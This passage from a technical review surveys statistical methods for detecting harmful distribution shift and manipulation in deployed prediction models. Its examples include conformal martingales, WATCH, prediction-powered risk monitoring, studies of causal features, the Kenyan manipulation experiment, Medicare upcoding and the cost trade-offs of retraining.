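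Han and Qu ran three variants of the system on every combination of dataset and forecasting model, with three random seeds each, for 135 runs. If the guarantee held at the 5% level, at most about seven runs would be expected to have any alarms. Every run had at least 18, and one had 1,340.

Some of these alarms may have been correct, because real weather and traffic do change. Control experiments give clearer evidence. When Han and Qu gave the martingale exchangeable random scores, at most 1 run in 60 had an alarm. They then ran the whole system on artificial data with a fixed pattern and independent noise, so there was no drift to detect. All 60 runs had alarms, the first within 67 steps. The betting procedure therefore worked as intended on exchangeable scores, but the scores the system produced were not exchangeable.

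One likely reason is that successive outcomes shared 95 of their 96 values, because each forecast covered the next 96 time steps and the system moved forward one step at a time. A single unusual value could therefore affect 96 scores in a row. The additional model also kept changing in response to its errors, which altered the later scores. The controls do not show how much the overlap and the model's changes each contributed. Two other sequential detectors, applied to the same p-values, also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

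Credit data have a similar overlap. If outcomes are measured over 18 months, the periods for borrowers who took out loans in January and February overlap by 17 months, so a recession in that time would make both groups' outcomes unusual. Han and Qu recommend running the monitor, exactly as deployed, on data without drift and reporting how often it raises an alarm. For a lender, the test data would have to reproduce the overlap between groups of borrowers, because a monitor that passes a test on independent borrowers could still raise too many false alarms on real ones.

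### WATCH: allowing for covariate shift

A monitor can be valid and still raise alarms about changes that do no harm. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to adapt to mild covariate shift and raise an alarm only if something else has changed. It tests the joint hypothesis that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that WATCH has correctly estimated how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

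WATCH uses these estimates to weight the old cases when calculating a p-value. Suppose half of a lender's old loans went to students, whose repayment is harder to predict. If 10% of the old student loans and 2% of the other old loans have higher strangeness scores than a new loan, the new loan's ordinary p-value is about 6%. If students now make up 90% of borrowers, its weighted p-value is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%, or 9.2%. The loan counts as less strange because hard-to-predict borrowers have become more common.

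A second martingale uses only the inputs. When it crosses a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and derives the weights from that classifier. If both martingales raise an alarm, WATCH attributes it to a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct, but if only the main martingale does, it attributes the alarm to concept drift.

The main martingale needs the true outcome of every case it monitors. If the hypothesis holds, the chance that the martingale ever raises an alarm at threshold c is at most 1/c. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the general theorem behind this guarantee, after finding a counterexample with three observations. The corrected version requires that, once the values of earlier cases are known, a new case does not depend on their order. This condition holds under the simple covariate shift that WATCH assumes, but not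 for a time series in which each value depends mainly on the one before it.

If the classifier estimates the weights poorly, the main martingale can also raise an alarm when P(Y|X) has not changed. The guarantee does not limit such alarms, because the second part of the hypothesis is then false.

Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 cases in data from a US survey of medical spending. The standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH adapted to the shift and raised none. They also introduced harmful concept drift into three datasets and compared the average number of cases each method took to raise an alarm. Every method had a nominal 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

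| Dataset | WATCH | Standard martingale | Tracking how often prediction intervals miss the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Both martingales were at least three times as fast as tracking the misses directly. WATCH was no faster than the standard martingale, so its advantage is avoiding some unnecessary alarms.

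WATCH is a form of invariance test that uses all the model's inputs as the feature set. It does not measure harm directly, and a change that makes outcomes easier to predict can also set it off.

WATCH's diagnosis could mislead a lender about gaming. In case B of the earlier example, the purchase of old accounts changed both P(X) and P(Y|X). With enough cases, both martingales would raise an alarm, and WATCH would attribute the change to an extreme covariate shift alone. In case C, where the mix of applicants stayed the same, WATCH would correctly diagnose concept drift.

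### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A more direct way to detect harm is to estimate the model's loss. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, test the hypothesis

R̄_t ≤ R₀ + ε at every time t

where R₀ is the model's expected loss before deployment, R̄_t is its average expected loss from deployment to time t, and ε is the owner's tolerance.

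The method needs some true labels at each step, but it also uses unlabelled cases. A second model predicts their labels, and the labelled cases show how far those predictions distort the estimated loss:

Estimated loss = loss on unlabelled cases with predicted labels + (loss on labelled cases with true labels − loss on labelled cases with predicted labels)

Suppose a fraud model has an error rate of 8% on unlabelled payments, measured against labels predicted by a second model. On labelled payments, its error rate is 12% against the true labels and 9% against the predicted ones. The predicted labels therefore understate the error rate by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 11%. If the second model is poor, the estimate is noisier but still right on average. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the weight given to the predicted labels based on how useful they were in earlier steps.

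The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average loss since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original loss plus the tolerance. The owner can cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm without assuming anything about how the distribution changes or how accurate the second model is. However, the cases must be independent, the loss must be bounded, and the labelled cases must be a random sample of current traffic. The main experiments set the cap at 25%, much higher than the usual 5%.

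In these experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images until an image classifier's loss passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the labelled cases raised one at about step 800, and one that used no labels never did. When a small language model began to receive harder questions, its loss passed the limit at step 280. Zhang and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only labelled cases did so at step 530. The alarm came earlier when the predicted labels were better, at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labelling models and step 450 with the strongest.

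The improvement is useful but modest, and averaging over the whole period since deployment can make the monitor slow. Suppose a model's loss is 5% for 36 months and then jumps to 15%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the average loss does not pass 7% until more than nine months after the jump, even with perfect measurement.

Random labels are also hard to obtain in lending. Some borrowers default within months, but the lender cannot confirm that the others have repaid until the outcome period ends, so the first labels to arrive are disproportionately defaults. A payments company could obtain random labels more easily by having investigators check one in every 16 payments, chosen at random.

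This method responds to a rise in the average loss whatever the cause, so it is not an invariance test. That is an advantage for an owner who mainly wants to know whether the model has become worse.

### Two signals that need no new labels

Nguyen and colleagues developed CALD, a monitor for tabular foundation models that needs no labels from the new data. It briefly retrains the last part of a copy of the model to give different predictions from the original on a new batch, while staying correct on a small set of old labelled cases. If the new batch resembles the old data, these goals conflict, and the loss on the old cases stays relatively high. If the batch is different enough, the copy can change its predictions there while making fewer mistakes on the old cases.

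CALD tests the hypothesis that the new inputs come from the old distribution. It raises an alarm if the loss on the old cases is lower than in 95% of trials with batches known to be normal. With 50 such trials, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 7% for one batch, if the owner fixes the settings in advance and the batches are exchangeable. This guarantee does not cover a year of monitoring.

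CALD also responded to changes that barely affected accuracy, so Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a drop in the model's confidence as a second signal. To measure the drop, they took the average probability the model had given to the correct labels on old data and subtracted its average confidence in its predictions on the new batch. The combined monitor raised an alarm only if both signals crossed their thresholds.

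They tested it on 15 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. The table gives the share of correct decisions. The figures for the confidence drop alone are averages of the paper's results for the individual datasets.

| Alarm rule | Silence on 7 benign shifts | Alarm on 8 harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 50% | 80% |
| Confidence drop alone | 76% | 97% |
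| Both required | 83% | 77% |

The combination avoided many of the unnecessary alarms that CALD alone raised, and it missed few additional harmful shifts. In data on credit card defaults, the share of benign shifts that correctly raised no alarm rose from 0% to 62%. But the confidence drop alone did much better than the combination on harmful shifts and only slightly worse on benign ones, so these results give little reason to prefer the more complicated monitor when catching harmful shifts is the priority.

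On a bank marketing dataset, the combination correctly raised no alarm only 23% of the time, because the model's confidence fell sharply. Accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, just under the cut-off for harm, so some owners would have wanted an alarm.

CALD is a drift statistic that takes the model into account, but neither of its signals tests invariance. Nguyen and colleagues also changed the labels of ten datasets but not the inputs. Accuracy fell by at least 52 percentage points on each, yet CALD's ability to detect the change stayed close to its no-shift level on nine of them. This limit applies to every label-free monitor, and adding the confidence signal cannot overcome it.

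### Which loans prepay

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, presents a monitor for models that predict whether borrowers will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance, and prepayments can rise across the board. The model may then need a higher overall level but still rank loans correctly. Xu therefore separates the two kinds of change:

log-odds of prepayment = α + β × (log-odds predicted by the model)

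The level α can change every month. The slope β measures how strongly the model's scores are related to prepayment, and when β = 0 the scores carry no information about it.

The monitor takes the number of prepayments in a month as given and uses only which loans prepaid. Suppose exactly one of two loans prepays, and the model gave the first loan three times the odds of the second. The chance that the first loan is the one that prepaid is 75% if β is 1, about 63% if β is 0.5, and 50% if β is 0. A refinancing wave that doubles both loans' odds leaves these chances unchanged, so the calculation doesn't depend on α.

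The monitor tests the hypothesis that the slope never falls below a limit. Xu measured the slope of one model at the start, took the lower end of its confidence interval and subtracted a tolerance of 0.10, which gave a limit of 0.646. Each month, the monitor calculates how many times more likely the observed prepayments are if the slope is below the limit than if it is at the limit. It multiplies these monthly ratios together, like the bettor's winnings, and raises an alarm when their product reaches 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5% if the equation is correct and loans are independent given the month's general conditions.

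The equation is only an approximation. For a model retrained every January, a test at the 5% level rejected the equation's straight-line form in 19 of the last 116 months, compared with about six rejections expected by chance.

Each month, the monitor needs the outcome of every loan it covers. The lender sees prepayment immediately, but a version of the monitor for default would have to wait much longer for outcomes.

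Xu applied the method to 1.3 million mortgages from the US company Freddie Mac. Between January 2016 and August 2025, the slope test raised no alarm for either the regularly retrained model or one frozen in 2015. A separate monitor of the overall level raised an alarm for both in January 2018. A third rule, which looks for any change in slope, detected a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019. Its guarantee is weaker, because it only ensures that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. Xu chose this version of the slope test as the main one after seeing results from the mortgage data, so the mortgage results are less convincing than those from a test fixed in advance.

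A lender should also be careful with the AUROC, because much of its monthly movement may occur without any change in the relation between scores and outcomes. In the same data, Xu kept each month's loans and number of prepayments, held the slope constant, and redrew at random which loans prepaid. For the retrained model, this reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in the AUROC from 2004 to 2015 and 70% after that, although both estimates are imprecise.

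Xu then ran simulations with 4,000 loans a month for 144 months. With the usual industry thresholds, the PSI and an AUROC chart raised alarms in almost every run even when the slope was constant. Xu next set each monitor's threshold to give about 5% false alarms when the slope stayed at the limit, and compared a variant of the slope test with two alternatives. One was a CUSUM chart, which adds up successive deviations so that small changes accumulate. The table gives the share of runs with an alarm.

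| Simulated change | Slope test | CUSUM of scores | AUROC chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope falls from 1 to 0.55 | 99% | 100% | 4% |
| Slope falls from 1 to 0.70 | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| 20% of scores shuffled among loans | 0% | 99.8% | 8% |
| Large rise in overall level only | 0% | 81% | 5% |
| Different mix of scores only | 0% | 74% | 17% |

As intended, the slope test did not respond to changes in level or mix. But it took a median of 45 months to detect the fall to 0.55, compared with 16 for the CUSUM chart. It never detected the shuffled scores, probably because the overall slope stayed above 0.646.

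This monitor tests a weaker form of invariance than the one defined earlier. The feature set contains only the model's score, and the outcome rate for a given score may change as long as the slope stays above its limit.

### What manipulation might do to these monitors

None of the four papers tested its monitor against people trying to change a prediction. Xu's test with shuffled scores comes closest, since shuffling makes some loans' scores unrelated to their real chance of prepayment. But shuffling raises some scores and lowers others, whereas a person gaming a credit model wants a better score.

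The earlier example of old accounts illustrates what a slope test for default might detect. A model fitted to the starting group has a slope of 1. In case B, where a third of the account holders bought their accounts, the slope falls to about 0.56. If only 5% of holders are buyers, it is about 0.92. A lender with a tolerance of 0.10 would set its limit at about 0.9, so it would eventually detect the extreme gaming in case B but probably not the milder gaming at 5%.

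The confidence signal could also fail because a successful manipulator often obtains a confident prediction, such as a very low risk of default. If manipulated records increase the model's average confidence, the combined monitor becomes less likely to raise an alarm, even when CALD has detected the change in the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an overconfident model could suppress correct alarms in this way.

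Prediction-powered monitoring doesn't depend on how the manipulation works, because investigators who check random cases will find some of the manipulated ones. However, it isn't designed to raise an alarm while the increase in the error rate stays within the tolerance. In the earlier example of a model with a 10% error rate, successful evaders who make up a share e of traffic raise the error rate by 0.9 × e. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the increase stays within the tolerance until evaders make up about 5.6% of traffic. An organised group that knew the tolerance could stay below that share indefinitely.

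## Evidence from real datasets and from people gaming deployed models

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, found that models using all the features did at least as well as models using only the causes of the outcome on each of 16 real prediction tasks. In theory, the models using only causes should stay accurate when other relations in the data change. Nobody had a reason to game the models in that study, so the result may not apply to manipulation. Better evidence on gaming comes from an experiment in Kenya that paid people to fool a model, and from the diagnoses that US health insurers report to the government.

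### Causal features in 16 prediction tasks

The tasks included predicting who has diabetes, who is unemployed and which patients die in hospital. Each dataset covered several domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes data, which serve as environments. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some domains, then measured their accuracy on new records from those domains and on records from domains not used in training.

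The researchers sorted each task's features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A broader "arguably causal" set also included features that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, only four were classed as causal, including education and past smoking. Obesity and diet were arguably causal, because diabetes and its treatment can change both. High blood pressure was anti-causal, because diabetes makes it more likely.

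Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, from tree ensembles to neural networks. Allowing for sampling error, the models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in the domains they were trained on and in new ones. In seven tasks, models that used only the causal features often did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone, which makes a model impossible to game but also useless.

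Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, models using all the features lost significantly less accuracy in a new domain than models using causal features. Hospital mortality was the only task where the causal model lost less, and there it predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

Surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in unfamiliar domains in all five tasks. On their own, anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in familiar domains, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in unfamiliar domains.

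Automated methods did not improve the results of the causal approach. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction, which returns the features common to every accepted set, on six tasks, and it returned a cause in only one. They also tried several methods that train a model to rely on stable relations, but none did better than ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features.

Nastl and Hardt probably misclassified some features, so they also tested 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none clearly beat the full set. The exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. In that task, accuracy in new domains improved when the model ignored which skill the question tested, even though the skill almost certainly affects the answer.

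### Why using every feature helped

This may be because many of the domains differed mainly in how common each kind of record was. If P(Y|X) is the same in every domain, so is the best prediction for a given record, and dropping informative features can only reduce accuracy. Causal features protect against the worst-case shift, which may be very different from the one that occurs. In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only after a strong shift.

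*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, based on hidden causes that affect both the features and the outcome. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers in each of two towns. In the prosperous town, 200 have large savings and repay at 90%, while the other 800 repay at 80%. In the struggling town, people save more in case they lose their jobs, so 800 have large savings. They repay at 60%, and the other 200 at 50%. In both towns, people with large savings are 10 percentage points more likely to repay. But in the combined data, people with large savings repay at 66% and everyone else at 74%, so a model that uses only savings predicts that people with large savings are less likely to repay.

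Adding a feature such as local rents could correct this. Rents may have no effect on repayment, but they reflect the state of the local economy, which the lender does not observe. Reddy and colleagues show that such proxies can improve predictions when hidden causes vary between environments. In a simulation with a similar reversal, several methods designed to find stable relations made the same mistake as ordinary regression.

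An owner with some labelled cases from the new environment could use them to choose between a causal model and a broader one. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied how many cases this takes in linear regression. If two candidate models' expected squared errors in the new environment differ by Δ, the number of cases required is proportional to 1/Δ, so halving Δ doubles the number. With fewer cases, no method can reliably match the better model. Ordinary validation, which picks the model with the lower error on the labelled cases, may need a number proportional to 1/Δ².

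Kostin and colleagues also show that large shifts in the causal system produce large differences between candidates. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when a lot has changed but the outcome still depends on its causes in the same way. *CAFE* (2026) uses causal structure to construct new features. In tests where the outcome's relation to its causes changed, the method stayed more robust than its competitors under low and moderate disturbances, but lost its advantage when the relation had changed enough.

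These results don't settle whether causal features help against gaming, because incomes and jobs differ between US states for reasons other than people trying to fool a model. Once people respond to a model, the features that helped in the 16 tasks may become the easiest to fake. Góis and colleagues' theorems, described earlier, concern this situation. Nastl and Hardt's study does show that a lender that discards every non-causal feature may lose much of its accuracy, even if nobody games the model.

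The study also has limited bearing on monitoring, because a feature can be valuable in a model even if its relation to the outcome is unstable, and that instability is a reason to monitor it.

### Ten years of Android malware

Learning stable relations has worked better for malware, which changes a great deal over time. In *TIF*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a ten-year dataset of Android apps, training detectors on earlier apps and testing them on later ones. Some families common in the training period, such as Dowgin, almost vanished from the test period, while new ones such as Artemis appeared.

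A detector normally learns from all its training data at once, so it may rely on a clue that worked well on average but was already losing its value. TIF instead divides the training data into periods by the date on which each app was observed. It builds on an existing method that minimises

Σ over periods e of [ R_e + λ × (dR_e/dw)² ]

where R_e is the detector's average loss in period e, and w is a number that multiplies its output scores. The derivative is taken at w = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. If it is far from zero, the detector would do better in that period with stronger or weaker scores, so the clues behind them have a different meaning there. The penalty weight λ determines how strongly training discourages this. TIF adapts the method to malware, partly by allowing for many different families within the malicious class.

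The adware family Airpush illustrates what such a detector might learn. A version from 2014 used a timer to show a notification every 24 hours. A later version used different code to get round Android 8's limits on background activity. Both fetched advertisements from a remote address and kept showing them in the background, as did another family, Hiddad. A detector that recognises this combination of behaviours may catch new variants whose code looks different.

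Zheng and colleagues found that TIF slowed the detectors' decline and outperformed earlier methods, particularly soon after deployment. This fits the idea that stable relations matter most under large shifts. But the result is only loosely comparable with those from the 16 tabular tasks, because TIF learns combinations of all available features instead of selecting causes.

Zheng and colleagues exclude attackers who know how the detector works and design changes to evade it. A clue may have lasted ten years because no malware author had a reason to remove it. If a detector began to rely on background advertising code, malware authors could disguise that code. Good performance under natural drift is therefore weak evidence that a detector can withstand targeted evasion.

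### Paying people in Kenya to fool a model

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya that tested what happens when people try to game a model. Lenders there offer loans through apps and assess applicants by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time, and borrowers had begun to learn which behaviour raised their credit limits.

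Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their app predicted other characteristics, such as income. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. The true incomes came from a survey at enrolment. Participants received a different challenge each week, assigned at random:

1. In control weeks they had no incentive to change their behaviour, so the app recorded their normal phone use.
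2. In other weeks the app paid them for one behaviour, for example 3 shillings per text. The response showed how costly that behaviour was to change.
3. In the final stage they could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed, for instance, that they had a high income.

The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by k actions a week costs a typical person ½ck² cents, where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. If each action adds b cents to the payment, the person's best response is to change the behaviour by b/c actions a week. The researchers fitted two rules for predicting income. The standard rule was fitted to normal behaviour using LASSO regression, which keeps only a few features. The robust rule minimised the error expected after people had responded to it. The table shows how much each action added to or subtracted from the payment.

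| Weekly behaviour | Difficulty of changing it (c) | Standard rule, cents | Robust rule, cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.591 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.038 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

Under the standard rule, a typical person should make about one extra call but send about 11 fewer texts, because texts are much easier to change. The robust rule therefore puts much less weight on outgoing texts.

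In the final stage, some participants knew only which characteristic the app was predicting, while others saw the exact rule and a calculator that showed how much they would earn. The table gives the prediction error (root mean squared error, in dollars) for income alone and for income, intelligence and overall phone activity together.

| Prediction | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, rule hidden | 3.24 | 3.23 |
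| Income, rule shown | 3.87 | 3.66 |
| All three, rule hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| All three, rule shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Across the three characteristics, revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When the robust rule was revealed, its error was 8% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), a revised analysis, reports that transparency reduced performance by an average of 17% for standard rules and 6% for robust ones.

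People responded most clearly to incentives in the weeks that rewarded a single behaviour, when each extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week. The response to the income rule was much noisier. Participants who saw the rule made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts, as it encouraged, but both changes were within the margin of error. Those who did not see it made fewer calls and sent more texts, so they appeared to guess the rule wrongly, though these changes may also have been due to chance.

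The income results come from only 91 participant-weeks with the standard rule shown and 74 with the robust one. The income rule was also weak to begin with. Three features of phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so a lender with a more accurate model would have more accuracy to lose.

This experiment measures how hard it is for people to change each feature, which the 16 tabular tasks could not. Fragility, as defined at the start, depends on that difficulty. Sending fewer texts does not make anyone richer, so a strict causal approach would exclude texts altogether. Björkegren and colleagues object that this treats excluded features as effortless to fake and included ones as impossible to fake, when most features can be faked with some effort. Their robust rule kept non-causal features and gave less weight to those that people could change easily.

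How much people differ in their ability to game a model also matters. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, a model could adjust its baseline and rank people as before. But in the experiment, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th, so a low number of texts could indicate either a high income or skill at gaming the model.

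Few lenders could run a months-long experiment to measure these costs. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the latest version of the study, tests whether a survey of hypothetical questions could replace the experiment. For an income rule that people are shown, the predicted error was $3.88 with the standard method, $3.64 with costs estimated from the survey and $3.59 with costs from the experiment. The survey therefore gave about four-fifths of the experiment's predicted improvement. For intelligence, the choice of method made little difference. All these results are the behavioural model's predictions and were not measured after people had responded.

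Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the common practice of retraining a model after people game it. One of the three features in the simulation was highly predictive but easy to change. The standard model's mean squared error rose from 0.27 before anyone responded to 3,961 afterwards. It fell to 626 after the first retraining and another round of gaming, and to 8.4 after the second, compared with 1.9 for the robust rule. When each retraining used only the latest round of data, the model kept alternating between high and low weights on the easy feature and never settled. The simulation was designed to show how badly the standard approach can fail, so these numbers are not a forecast for real lenders.

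### Ranking insurers by how strongly they game

The Kenyan researchers knew who had an incentive to game and what each person's income was. Regulators usually know neither. In Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people, private insurers report their members' diagnoses, and a public formula converts these into payments. Some insurers report diagnoses their members do not have, a practice called upcoding. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that upcoding costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

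A regulator could look for unusual reports, but this fails if gaming is common or if each insurer exaggerates only slightly. Chang and colleagues instead model each insurer's incentives. If a share d* of its members truly have a condition, the insurer reports the share d that maximises

R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

where R is the payment and c is the cost of exaggerating. The gaming deterrence parameter λ describes how reluctant the insurer is to game, so the worst offenders have the lowest values.

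In one of their examples, R(d) = d and c(d − d*) = (d − d*)². The insurer's best choice is then d = d* + 1/(2λ).

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence parameter λ | 10 | 30 |
| True share with the condition | 5% | 12% |
| Reported share | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest λ consistent with the report | 5 | 3.66 |

The regulator sees only the reported shares. Insurer 1's report of 10% could come from a true share of 5% with a λ of 10, a true share of zero with a λ of 5, or a true share of 10% reported honestly. The data therefore give only a lower limit for λ. Ranking insurers by this limit would make insurer 2 look worse because its members are sicker, even though it exaggerates less.

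Comparing what each insurer would report about the same people still reveals the insurers' order. For insurer 1's members, insurer 2 would report 6.7% instead of 10%, and for insurer 2's members, insurer 1 would report 17% instead of 13.7%. Insurer 1 reports more in both cases because it has the lower λ. Chang and colleagues prove that this comparison always gives the correct order under their assumptions.

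Each person has only one insurer, so the regulator has to use members with similar recorded characteristics to estimate what the other insurer would have reported. This closely resembles an invariance test in which the insurers are the environments and the reported diagnosis is the outcome. If one insurer reports a diagnosis more often than another for people with the same recorded characteristics, the method counts the difference as evidence of gaming.

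That interpretation requires strong assumptions. The recorded characteristics must be truthful and must account for every relevant difference in health between the insurers' members. The insurers must also face the same payments and the same basic costs of exaggerating. The model attributes any excess over the true rate to gaming, so an insurer could appear to be gaming because its doctors examine people more thoroughly and find more real illness. Since the ranking is relative, the top-ranked insurer may be gaming heavily or only slightly more than the rest.

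In synthetic data, where the true parameters were known, the method found the worst offenders with fewer audits than anomaly detection or screening by payment size. In real Medicare claims, its rankings correlated with the prevalence of for-profit healthcare providers, which researchers already suspected of encouraging upcoding. This supports using the ranking to decide whom to audit, but it does not establish that any particular insurer upcoded, because for-profit providers might also differ in their patients or in how thoroughly they record illness.

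### When using the model changes the outcome

P(Y|X) can also change because people use a model as intended. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high predicted risk is more likely to book a follow-up appointment, which may prevent the return. Researchers use the term "performativity" for this effect of a model on its own data.

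Suppose 1,000 patients have the same record, and that their risk of returning is 30% without an appointment and 18% with one. Before the hospital introduces the model, 20% of them get an appointment, so 276 return. Afterwards, 80% of another 1,000 such patients get one, so only 204 return. The invariance test used earlier for old accounts gives a z of about 3.8, a clear violation, even though nobody has manipulated anything and the patients are as ill as before.

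If the violation led the hospital to retrain the model on the new outcomes without recording who had an appointment, the model would predict a low risk for these patients. Doctors might then stop booking the appointments that kept them out of hospital.

Comparing only patients who received the same treatment solves part of the problem. In the example, if doctors choose whom to book at random, the risk among patients without an appointment is 30% in both periods. But suppose half the patients are frail, with an untreated risk of 40%, and the others have an untreated risk of 20%. If frailty is not in the record and doctors start booking appointments for all the frail patients, the return rate among those without an appointment falls to 20%. The test would show a violation even though no individual's untreated risk had changed.

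Feng and colleagues therefore define a model's performance by what would happen to each patient with an appointment and without one. The hospital observes only one of these outcomes. It can estimate the other from ordinary records if they contain everything that influenced the doctor's choice, or it can assign some appointments at random. Random assignment removes the bias but denies some patients an appointment their doctor would have booked.

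The hospital must also decide what counts as a failure. It could monitor the model's average performance, its performance in particular groups of patients, or whether its predictions are too extreme for any kind of patient. Feng and colleagues explain that the strictest criterion can detect a problem sooner, but its alarms are harder to interpret because the model may have been wrong about a small group from the beginning.

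Other effects of deployment could look like gaming. Patients might choose another hospital because they distrust the model, and insurers might change what they cover based on the model's predictions. In lending, a model that sets interest rates directly affects repayment, because a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay. A lender that finds a violation should check whether its own decisions changed before it suspects customers of gaming the model.

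### Intent, missing outcomes and undetected manipulation

Records rarely show why people acted as they did. An extra diagnosis may come from fraud or from a careful examination. Malware authors may rewrite their code to avoid detection or because a new version of Android broke it. The reason matters when a model's owner has to choose between correcting the model and accusing someone of fraud.

Comparisons also depend on outcomes that nobody observed, such as what another insurer would have reported about the same person. If insurer 2's members are sicker in ways that the records omit, a larger sample will make the estimated difference between insurers more precise but no less biased. Random assignment made the Kenyan comparison credible because participants who saw the rule were otherwise similar to those who did not.

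Manipulation that succeeds completely may never be labeled as manipulation in the data. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious apps, and analysts later identify 60 of the 100 it missed. The known detection rate is 900 out of 960, or 93.8%. The attackers then improve, so the detector catches only 800 of 1,000, and analysts identify only 50 of the 200 it missed. The known rate rises to 800 out of 850, or 94.1%, while the true rate falls from 90% to 80%. The undiscovered apps remain in the records as harmless, so an error-based monitor and an invariance test would both count the detector's mistakes as correct predictions. Retraining on those records would also teach the detector to classify such apps as harmless.

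An experiment can sometimes measure manipulation that is invisible in individual records. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer. The Indonesian study's researchers could not tell which households had misreported, and could estimate the total only because some households had been asked the census question and others had not.

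## Experiments on when to retrain

When a monitor raises an alarm, the lender still has to decide whether to retrain the model. Retraining takes engineers' time, and the new model may have faults that the old one lacked. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, weighs these drawbacks against the expected loss from keeping an outdated model.

### The basic inequality

Let p be the probability that a real change has occurred, L the loss that retraining would then avoid, and C the cost of retraining. Retraining is worthwhile if

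p × L > C

which means that p must exceed C / L. Suppose retraining costs $20,000 and would avoid a loss of $100,000. The threshold is then 0.2. If the probability of a real change is 30%, retraining has an expected benefit of $30,000 and the lender should go ahead. If it is 10%, the expected benefit is only $10,000 and the lender should keep the old model.

Whether an alarm pushes p above the threshold depends on the monitor's false-alarm rate. Suppose a harmful change occurs in 5% of months, and the monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those months and in 10% of the others. In 1,000 months it would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so p after an alarm is about 30%. If the false-alarm rate were 20%, p would be about 17%, and an alarm alone would not justify retraining.

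The avoidable loss also depends on timing. If the change costs the lender $10,000 a month and would otherwise go uncorrected for ten months, immediate retraining avoids a $100,000 loss. But if the lender must wait six months for enough outcomes to fit a better model, retraining avoids only $40,000 and the threshold rises to 0.5. Label delay therefore weakens the case for retraining even when the lender is fairly sure something has changed.

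In a smaller example from Katz, retraining might cost about $1,000, which covers four hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour and an allowance for faulty deployments. If outdated forecasts cost $500 a day, retraining pays off when the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. Katz recommends halving and doubling the estimated costs to see whether the decision changes. In the lender's case, doubling C alone raises the threshold to 40%, so an alarm that puts p at 30% would no longer justify retraining.

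Katz also suggests fitting a simple "shadow" model to recent data and comparing it with the deployed one. If the shadow model does much better, retraining will probably help. If both do badly, the problem may be in the features, the labels or the data pipeline, and a new model may not fix it. This comparison addresses L directly, while a drift statistic mainly addresses p.

### A cost for every schedule

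Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, extend the trade-off to a series of decisions. If c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period, then

Total cost = eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods)

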